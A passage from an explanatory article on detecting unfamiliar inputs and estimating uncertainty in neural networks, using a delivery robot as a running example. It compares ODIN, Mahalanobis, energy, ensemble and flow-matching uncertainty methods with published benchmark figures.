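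so confidence rises more when it is more sensitive to the pixels. In the networks that Liang and colleagues tested, that sensitivity tended to be greater for familiar images, even when a familiar and an unfamiliar image started with the same confidence. The step therefore raises the confidence of familiar images more and widens the gap. This is an observation about trained networks, and nothing guarantees that it holds for every unfamiliar input.

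The network has to run forward on each image, then backward to get the gradient, then forward again, which roughly triples the computation. This matters on a small robot that checks ten images a second.

In the original headline result, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images cropped from another photo collection. But when Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested it on the other 20, ODIN only lowered the miss rate from 84.1% to 81.1%.

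The ODIN researchers also chose the temperature and step size using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset, although they reported that the choice of dataset mattered little. The delivery robot's engineers have no sample of the unfamiliar inputs the robot will meet. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the method so that engineers could choose the step size without any unfamiliar images.

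### Mahalanobis distance

Just before computing the logits, a classifier represents each image as a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Images of a canal and a lawn can have different features even when they produce the same logits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built such a score. Engineers first run the training images through the network and average the features for each label, which gives a class mean μ_c. They then compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means and which all the classes share. The score of a new image with features *f(x)* is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for that variation:

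s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features, and the "sidewalk" class has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), so the features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is more suspicious because it is four standard deviations from the mean in the second feature, while sidewalks often differ from the mean by 2 in the first.

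Using one mean per class and one shared covariance assumes that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that such clouds lead to label probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But features with other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. If images of sidewalks vary far more than images of curbs, a shared covariance will fit both poorly.

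Lee and colleagues strengthened the basic Mahalanobis score by adding a small gradient step like ODIN's and combining distances from several layers of the network. These additions account for much of the published performance. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, plain confidence missed 68% of them, the basic Mahalanobis score 45% and ODIN 13%. The gradient step alone cut the Mahalanobis miss rate to 8%, and both additions cut it to 4%. In the headline result, on a network trained on CIFAR-100, the full method detected 90.9% of unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

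The basic Mahalanobis score takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network. The full method repeats the gradient step for every layer it uses, so it can be much slower than ODIN. It also needs examples to set the step size and the weight of each layer. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset for this.

They then repeated the tuning without any unfamiliar images, using familiar ones that they had deliberately altered to fool the network. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the Mahalanobis score tuned this way still beat ODIN tuned on real unfamiliar images. In the other three, the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and for one network trained on CIFAR-100 the loss was severe:

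| Method | Miss rate, tuned on house numbers | Miss rate, tuned on altered familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence (no tuning) | 80% | 80% |
| ODIN | 37% | 88% |
| Mahalanobis, full method | 8% | 58% |

Without the right examples for tuning, ODIN did worse than the baseline it was designed to improve.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that needs only the logits *zₖ*:

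E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Higher energy means less trust in the prediction. Suppose one image produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, and another produces 1, −2 and −3. Every logit of the second image is 3 lower, but the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top label gets a confidence of 0.936 in both cases. The energies are about −4.07 and −1.07, so a threshold of −2 would flag only the second image.

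The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit, here −4.07 + 4 and −1.07 + 1, both about −0.07. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues show a real example in which a familiar photograph and an image of a house number got confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

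Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data, but ordinary training does not ensure this. The usual training loss, like the softmax, depends only on differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same loss as logits of 1, −2 and −3. Trained networks often produce larger logits for familiar images, but engineers have to check whether their own network does.

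The energy score adds almost no computation, and only its threshold needs tuning. Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature, as ODIN does, made detection worse. On CIFAR-10, the energy score cut the average miss rate across six unfamiliar datasets from 51% to 33%, compared with 36% for ODIN and 37% for the Mahalanobis score.

The improvement in AUROC was smaller. The average rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on pictures of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. On CIFAR-100, the energy score missed 74% of the unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis score missed only 54%, so the ranking of the methods depended on the dataset.

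### Later families

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort methods by whether engineers need to control the network's training, and treat methods built on large pretrained models separately. The scores described so far all work on a network that is already trained.

In outlier exposure, engineers collect images that belong to none of the known classes and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels for them. The delivery robot's network would learn to output 25% for each label on photographs of rivers and rooftops, for example. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that directly lowers energy on familiar images and raises it on the collected ones, a constraint that ordinary training lacks. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced the miss rate to 8.5% and the energy version reduced it to 3.3%, with little effect on accuracy. Their outliers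 came from a collection of 80 million small web images, so the network was trained on an enormous variety of things outside its classes.

Nearest-neighbor scores drop the assumption of Gaussian clouds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the features of the training images, scaled to length 1, and scores a new image by its distance to the *k*-th closest of them:

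s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If *k* is 10, for example, an image scores low only if at least ten training images have similar features, so a few mislabeled or odd training images cannot make a canal look familiar. The method can also handle sidewalks that form several separate clusters, such as brick, concrete and gravel. However, storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes of memory at ordinary precision, unless engineers keep only a sample.

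*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps an even simpler record of the training data. It stores the range of each of the network's internal values during training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. The paper concludes that monitors based on internal values give more insight than those based on outputs but often need a lot of computation, while output-based monitors are simple but unreliable when the network is confidently wrong.

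Another approach uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text and measures how well an image matches a written label. Engineers can enter the four ground types as labels, apply the softmax to the match scores, and use the largest probability as before. They can also add labels for things the robot should not drive on. If "canal" matches an image better than "grass" does, the monitor raises an alarm.

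*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses other models to generate category labels, so that a person doesn't have to think of unfamiliar categories such as canals. GPT-4 writes labels for the known categories, and LLaVA, a model that accepts both images and text, proposes labels for unknown ones. The method then keeps the proposal that is least like the known label. This should work best for things quite unlike the known classes, and the paper uses it for such cases.

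"Out-of-distribution" also means something different for these models. CLIP's training data probably includes thousands of images of canals, so a canal is unfamiliar only because it is missing from the engineers' list.

### One benchmark for all of them

Early papers used their own test images, which made their results hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) evaluated nearly 40 methods under the same rules. They divided the unfamiliar images into near cases, which are hard to tell from the training classes, and far cases, which are easier. For the delivery robot, a brick plaza might be a near case and the inside of an elevator a far one.

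The table gives AUROC for some of the methods, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
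| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest before the network computes its logits. It was the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbors were the best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain confidence on ImageNet's near cases. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) had called plain confidence a baseline "nontrivial to surpass", which was still true on near cases.

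The Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing on near ImageNet cases. The relative Mahalanobis score, a 2021 variant, fixes much of this by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. Suppose a sidewalk in odd lighting has a squared distance of 60 from its class and 62 from the overall Gaussian, while a metal grating has distances of 55 and 48. The ordinary score ranks the sidewalk as more unfamiliar, with 60 against 55. The relative score ranks the grating as more unfamiliar, with 7 against −2, because the odd lighting raised both of the sidewalk's distances and the subtraction removed its effect.

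The gap between near and far cases on ImageNet exists partly by definition, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. They sorted the test sets for the smaller datasets by content, and the gap did not always appear there. On CIFAR-100, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 on near cases and 0.78 on far ones.

Outlier exposure helped mainly when the test images resembled the outliers used in training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the near AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the near AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 but lowered the far AUROC from 0.90 to 0.89. Retraining methods that don't use outliers also did best on small datasets. Generalized ODIN, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on far CIFAR-10 cases but only 0.71 on near ImageNet cases.

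Zhang and colleagues also found that plain confidence added almost nothing to the network's running time, whereas ASH and nearest neighbors were among the methods that could take orders of magnitude longer. A robot with little onboard computing power may be unable to run the most accurate method for its data.

### Changing the network

The ranking also depends on the type of network, or backbone, that supplies the logits and features. When Zhang and colleagues switched from a convolutional network to transformers, ASH got much worse and the relative Mahalanobis score got much better. The transformers labeled about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the convolutional network, but they were no better overall at detecting unfamiliar images.

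More recent results agree. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), versions of the Mahalanobis score came second on both transformers tested, behind the paper's own method, which adapts to images during testing. Some newer scores work only on certain network designs. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared methods on ten ImageNet networks but had to leave out three methods because they rely on components that some of the networks lack.

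There is less evidence for the large pretrained networks that developers increasingly build on. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier on inputs far from the training data but gave mixed results on nearer ones. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, beat the ordinary classifier on both after they added a simple classification layer. But *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) found no comprehensive benchmark results for DINOv2 in the literature and could report only its own method's results on that network.

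*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) shows what such AUROC values mean for false alarms. It adds a second signal, based on the network's features, to an existing score. The table gives the share of familiar ImageNet images that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones. The miss rates above use the reverse convention.

| Network | Near, plain confidence | Near, with added signal | Far, plain confidence | Far, with added signal |
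|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 66% | 63% | 51% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 82% | 69% | 52% | 44% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 71% | 64% | 49% | 43% |

The added signal helps in every case. But at ten images a second, a 63% false-positive rate means about six false alarms every second. A robot that stopped at each alarm would hardly move, and raising the threshold enough for it to move would mean missing many more unfamiliar images.

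### Tuning without seeing the unfamiliar

Published figures are also too optimistic when researchers tune a method on the kind of image they test it on. Zhang and colleagues criticize the original ODIN work for this and tune on separate unfamiliar images whose classes do not appear in the test. However, their tuning images for ImageNet come from the same collection as one of the far test sets, so a method tuned on them still has an advantage that a robot's engineers would lack.

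Recent papers have tried to make the comparison more realistic. *TriScore* (2026) compares itself only with methods that can be added to a trained classifier without retraining or extra unfamiliar data, 15 in all. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses images of random noise instead of real unfamiliar images in its tuning set. Noise is always available, but it looks nothing like a brick plaza, so settings that detect it well may not suit unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

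Flawed test images also remain in use. Zhang and colleagues excluded a resized version of the scene dataset LSUN, which the original ODIN and energy papers both used, because its images contain obvious artifacts that a detector can pick up without recognizing anything new about the content. They also warned against ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images on which the plain confidence score fails for one particular network, because that choice biases any comparison with that score. *DAVIS* (2026) still uses both datasets.

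### When familiar things look different

The standard tests compare clean images of familiar classes with images of new classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version whose familiar set included blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes. The AUROC of plain confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near ImageNet cases and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far ones, and most other methods lost more than 0.10 on near cases.

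This version of the test counts an alarm for a blurred sidewalk as a mistake. Some of those alarms might be useful on a robot, because the classifier labeled only 54% of the mixed familiar images correctly. An operator cannot tell from the scores whether the ground is a new type or the camera lens is dirty, and the two call for different responses.

### Beyond classifiers

All these results come from networks that choose among labels, but many robot models output a distance, a speed or a position. Zhang and colleagues tested three simple scores on a network that estimates age from faces, using pictures of textures and places as the unfamiliar inputs. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.58 on textures and 0.40 on places, so the network was usually more confident when shown a place than when shown a face. Energy did worse on textures, at 0.45, than on places, at 0.64.

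The researchers could compute the scores because that network used a softmax over 101 possible ages. A network that outputs a single number, such as the distance to the curb, has no softmax or set of logits to compare. Engineers could still measure distances between its features, or train several such networks and compare their outputs.

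## What does disagreement between models reveal?

Disagreement between models reveals inputs for which the training data allowed more than one answer. Suppose engineers train five networks on the same images of sidewalks and roads. All five fit those images, so they give similar outputs for similar scenes, but nothing forces them to give similar outputs for a canal. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all five networks share, and wider networks tend to disagree less.

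### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed what is now the standard version. Engineers train the same network design *M* times, each time from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different random order. Training can end in many solutions that fit the data about equally well, so these two sources of randomness are enough to make the networks differ. For a new input, the engineers run every network (or member) and average the probabilities:

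p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

An older technique, bootstrapping, trains each ensemble member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse. They recommend five members by default. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that five members clearly outperform a single network and that using more than ten adds little.

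When the output is a number, each member predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the ensemble's total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a curb as 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 meters, each with a variance of 0.09. The variance between the estimates is 0.02, so the total variance is 0.11. For an oddly shaped curb, the estimates might be 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 meters. The variance between the estimates then rises to 0.50, even if each network still reports a variance of 0.09.

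This calculation doesn't compare the new input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which uses ensembles to replace slow engineering simulations, warns that closely correlated members produce a narrow spread even when they are all wrong. If all five of the delivery robot's networks mislabel the duckweed as "grass" with 92% confidence, their disagreement is zero.

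### Two kinds of 50%

An average of 50% can come from members that are all unsure or from members that are confident and contradict each other. Entropy separates the two cases. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the usual split for an ensemble:

H(average of pₘ) = average of H(pₘ) + mutual information

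The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual members' predictions, and engineers usually read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing which member produced a prediction would reveal about the predicted label, and engineers usually read it as epistemic uncertainty.

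The table works this out for an ensemble with an even number of members choosing between "sidewalk" and "road", using natural logarithms.

| Probability of "sidewalk" | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member outputs 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half output 25%, half 75% | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| Half output 0, half output 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

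All three ensembles average 50%, so a monitor that uses only the average confidence gives them the same score. The top row matches a scene where the sidewalk and road are paved in the same asphalt, and the bottom row matches one with cobblestones that appear in only a dozen training images.

### Cheaper substitutes

The compute needed to train an ensemble and the storage it takes up grow in proportion to the number of members, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out. The computation time for each image also grows in proportion unless the robot can run the members in parallel. Several methods instead get a spread of predictions from a single trained network.

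Monte Carlo dropout is the best-known way to approximate disagreement between models using a single network. Dropout sets a random set of a network's internal units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times with different units set to zero, and measure how much the outputs vary. This avoids training and storing several networks, but the robot still has to run the network several times.

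The Laplace approximation starts from how tightly the training data determine each weight. If changing a weight slightly makes the training loss rise steeply, the data determine it well. If the loss barely changes, many values would have fitted about equally well. The method therefore describes the plausible weights as a Gaussian cloud centered on the trained ones, with a covariance Σ equal to the inverse of the loss's curvature. Computing this for every weight in a large network is too expensive, so engineers usually do it for the last layer only. If that layer multiplies the features φ by its weights, the variance of an output is

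variance = φᵀ Σ φ

Suppose there are two features, and the second was rarely active during training, so the weight on the first has a variance of 0.01 and the weight on the second a variance of 1. An image with features (2, 0) then gets an output variance of 0.04, and one with features (0, 2) gets 4. As with the Mahalanobis distance, an image scores high when its features are unusual for the training data. The earlier layers stay fixed, so images of a canal and a lawn that produce the same features still get the same score.

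*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) studies an ensemble that needs no extra training, because its members are copies of one trained model with the weights rounded to fewer bits. Someone running a small model locally may already have a rounded copy.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, cast doubt on whether disagreement adds anything to a single network's confidence. They confirmed that ensembles disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But each member is also less confident on shifted images, which can be measured without an ensemble. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the average member was equally unsure, the level of disagreement was nearly identical, differing by a few percentage points at most.

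They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected photographs of the same classes. Both also improved on a single small network for much the same images, with per-image gains correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs.

All of Abe and colleagues' shifted images showed classes the networks had been trained on, so the study provides little evidence about objects with no label, such as the canal. They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

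Later theory supports their doubt. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns and there are more weights than training examples. It proves that an infinitely large ensemble of such networks makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and that the variance between members equals the expected squared gap between a member and the infinitely wide one. In these models, disagreement therefore measures how much a prediction would change if the network were larger, not how much data is missing. In the paper's experiments, real networks followed a similar pattern, but less sharply.

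Forcing an ensemble's members to differ more doesn't reliably help. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diversity often made ensembles of large networks worse.

Kirsch found another problem, which is that disagreement shrinks as networks get wider. The suggested explanation is that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, as an ensemble averages over its members. If independent predictions each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1 for averages of 4 and 0.05 for averages of 16. In a test where handwritten digits were the familiar images and clothing the unfamiliar ones, widening the networks lowered the mutual information but slightly raised the AUROC. A threshold chosen for a small network could therefore miss many unfamiliar images on a larger one, even though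 the score still ranks images well.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, citing comparisons that include the corrupted-image tests by Ovadia and colleagues. It adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. Before choosing an ensemble for a robot's image classifier, engineers should therefore compare five small networks with one large calibrated network that uses the same total compute. The case for an ensemble is stronger when the output is a number, because a single network trained to output its own variance can give arbitrary variances on unfamiliar inputs.

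### Planning with several predicted futures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) makes that last point about dynamics models, which predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. Its planner, PETS, uses five such networks. Each is trained on its own bootstrap sample and predicts a mean and a variance.

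PETS evaluates many possible action sequences. For each one, it simulates 20 copies of the robot, called particles, starting from the current state. In one version, PETS assigns each particle one of five networks for the whole simulation and draws every next state from that network's prediction. Particles that share a network drift apart because of noise, so their spread reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Differences between the particle averages for the five networks reflect epistemic uncertainty. PETS carries out only the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward, then plans again.

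Averaging the reward does not by itself make a robot cautious. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a wet steel plate at full speed or half speed. For full speed, four networks predict a reward of 10 and the fifth predicts a skid worth −10. For half speed, all five predict 5. Full speed has the higher average, 6 against 5, so a planner that maximizes average reward would choose it. A more cautious planner could subtract a penalty for the spread:

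value = average reward − λ × standard deviation

The standard deviation at full speed is 8. With λ = 0.5, full speed is worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 and half speed is still worth 5, so the robot slows down.

On a simulated running robot, PETS matched two widely used algorithms that learn without a dynamics model. It needed about one-eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and less than a hundredth as much as Proximal Policy Optimization. Of the models compared, a single network that predicted no variance gave the worst results when used for planning. All these tests were in simulation and measured how well the robot learned its task, not how safe it was.

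### Slowing down near a possible collision

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, had already used disagreement to control the speed of real robots. Their networks take a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and output a number *f*, which the logistic function *L* turns into a probability of collision. The robot adds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to the average before applying *L*:

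P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ)

The expected cost of a collision is proportional to *P* times the square of the speed. Suppose the mean of the networks' outputs is −3. If the networks all agree, *P* is 0.05. If their standard deviation is 2 and λ is 1, *P* rises to 0.27. A robot traveling at 2 meters per second would then have to slow to about 0.84 meters per second to have the same expected cost as when the networks agreed.

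Adding the standard deviation before applying *L* matters because the logistic function is nearly flat for large negative values. Networks that output −5 and −15 both give probabilities below 1%, so their disagreement would almost vanish if it were measured on the probabilities.

Kahn and colleagues combined bootstrapping with dropout. They used 50 bootstrapped networks in simulation but only five on the real robots because of real-time limits. They note that a small number of networks often gives inaccurate estimates and that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty.

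A small quadrotor learning to fly around a single obstacle had substantially fewer crashes with the uncertainty term than without it, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second and drove about as well, but this result comes from only two repetitions of each experiment.

The disagreement carried information about where caution was needed, at least in this simple setting. To check whether the robot had become safer simply because any extra penalty slows it down, the researchers replaced the standard deviation with a constant in simulation. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 made the quadrotor much safer but far too slow.

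### Faults that leave every observation looking normal

Researchers have also tested whether ensembles can detect changes in a simulated robot's sensors or body. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods in simulations with changed physical parameters or corrupted observations, and ensembles detected these changes best.

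*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft landing. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step run, so a detector had 334 steps to raise an alarm. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of seven faults. Runs without an alarm count as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector |
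|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the observations | 0.999 | 0.1 steps |
| Sudden shift in all observations | 0.997 | 0 steps |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 45 steps |
| Every movement scaled by a constant | 0.927 | 297 steps |
| Movement scaling that grows gradually | 0.869 | 326 steps |
| Observations arrive late | 0.697 | 323 steps |
| Movements scaled only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 steps |

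Changed observations were easy to detect because their values looked wrong. A delayed observation is a normal observation from up to ten steps earlier, so it looks strange only when compared with the action the robot has just taken. The delay was added to recordings afterward, so the test leaves out its effect on the landing. Scaling that occurs only with the main engine was even harder to detect, since most steps remain normal.

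The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, also uses an ensemble of dynamics models, but it measures prediction error rather than disagreement. It draws several predictions from each model, and its score is the distance between the actual next state and the closest prediction. Plain disagreement averaged 0.720, ranked fourth, and was not the best detector for any fault.

Models can agree and all be wrong. If a delivery robot's brakes have worn down, five dynamics models might still all predict a stop within two meters, so their disagreement stays near zero. A planner can use disagreement before the robot acts, but a monitor for changed dynamics has to compare the predictions with the outcome.

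Good ranking didn't guarantee a timely alarm either. The prediction-error detector's alarm threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data, and its scores rarely exceeded that until late in a run. A simpler detector based on running statistics, such as averages and trends over recent steps, raised the alarm for constant scaling after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899. Mild faults were also much harder to detect. The prediction-error detector's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.608 when they were 1.15 times. The comparison covers only one policy in one small simulated environment.

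### Policies too large to copy

Training and storing several copies of a large VLA is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate what an ensemble would show from one trained policy. Many recent VLAs produce actions by flow matching, which makes this harder. The policy starts from random noise *x*₀ and turns it into a sequence of movements over *T* small steps:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1/T) × u(xᵢ, tᵢ)

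Here *u* is the velocity that the network outputs at time tᵢ, which runs from 0 to 1. More steps approximate the learned path more accurately. A last-layer Laplace approximation describes the plausible weights, and a method must then calculate how uncertainty about those weights carries through all *T* steps to the final movements.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an earlier method, BayesDiff, gets this wrong. Under two mild conditions, BayesDiff's total variance is at most a constant divided by *T*. Calculating the movements more accurately therefore shrinks the reported uncertainty toward zero. In a two-dimensional example with 100 steps, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the variance that the researchers measured by rerunning the policy with 4,000 different draws of the weights.

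A simplified case shows the mistake. Suppose the state is a single number and the velocity is off by an unknown but fixed amount with variance σ². The error is the same at every step, so after *T* steps of length 1/*T* the final state is off by that amount, with variance σ². BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, so the errors partly cancel in its calculation, although in a real policy they all point the same way. Each step adds a variance of σ²/T², for a total of only σ²/T.

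Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) repairs this by also tracking the covariance *C* between the state and the weights, meaning how far the state's current error comes from the same weights that will affect the next step. In the simplified case, the covariance and the variance *P* of the state develop as follows:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ + σ²/T

Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ + 2Cᵢ/T + σ²/T²

*C* and *P* both start at zero. In a two-step example, the first step gives *C* = σ²/2 and *P* = σ²/4. The second step gives *P* = σ²/4 + σ²/2 + σ²/4 = σ², which is correct. Without the middle term, the result would be σ²/2. On three simulated manipulation tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the reference variance, while both versions of CoMP came within 0.2% of it.

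That reference still depends on the Laplace approximation, which can miss a lot. When the researchers made a VLA's instructions vaguer, uncertainty based on the ordinary last layer hardly changed. They then added the policy's internal representations of the images and the instruction to the uncertainty calculation as features, without changing the actions. With these features, uncertainty from CoMP and most of the other methods rose as the instructions became vaguer.

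The researchers also tested whether the score could warn of failure. They ran π0.5, a flow-matching VLA, on nine simulated tasks from LIBERO-90 that it completed between 30% and 70% of the time, and set each task's threshold using 20 runs. The better version, CoMP-UKF, classified runs as successes or failures with an accuracy of 0.794. Its alarm came on average a little under halfway through the maximum length of a run (a normalized detection time of 0.474). Both results were the best among the methods that need only one trained policy. Always predicting each task's more common outcome would have been right in at most about 70% of runs, so the score added useful information, but it still misclassified about one run in five.

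In another simulated test suite, ensembles of two separately trained policies did better than CoMP, but CoMP needs less storage. For SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, it stores 75 megabytes of extra data instead of a second 1.2-gigabyte policy.

Speed is the remaining obstacle. CoMP-UKF took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5 on an A100 data-center chip. In that time, a delivery robot moving at 2 meters per second would travel 3.7 meters. Even the fastest single-policy method in the comparison took half a second.

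## Is an unfamiliar input the same as an unsafe one?

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, since networks often handle new conditions correctly. They also make mistakes on scenes like those in their training data. OOD detectors built on ordinary classifiers also miss many unfamiliar inputs, and larger models and ensembles only partly fix this. But when camera images are badly degraded, a simple check for unfamiliarity can catch far more errors than a monitor that uses the network's internal values.

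The delivery robot could meet any of four combinations:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Dry sidewalk, labeled "sidewalk" | Road in the same asphalt as the sidewalk, labeled "sidewalk" |
| Unfamiliar input | Sidewalk under the robot's first snow, labeled "sidewalk" | Canal under duckweed, labeled "grass" |

An ideal OOD detector raises an alarm for both unfamiliar cases (bottom row), but the operator wants alarms for both unsafe cases (right-hand column). The detector would stop the robot needlessly on the snowy sidewalk and let it drive onto the asphalt road.

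### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by the right-hand column. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here *f* is the network and Ω(x) is the true label of *x*. Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging inputs outside this set. The scope depends on the network. If one network labels the snowy sidewalk correctly and another trained on the same images does not, an alarm is useful only for the second, although snow is unfamiliar to both.

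With this definition, engineers also don't have to decide where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the images become unfamiliar, but it is usually clear whether the network labelled each one correctly.

The researchers then calculated how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine unfamiliar ones. Of the nine, three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two networks per familiar dataset, this made 54 cases. Because they knew where every image came from, the researchers could simulate a detector that flagged all the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones.

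In most of the 18 cases with new classes, this flawless detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also mislabeled familiar images. It missed a larger share in the other cases, where it also rejected many correct labels. (Many OOD scores target naturally unfamiliar inputs rather than ones altered to fool the network, but Lee and colleagues designed the Mahalanobis score to detect both.)

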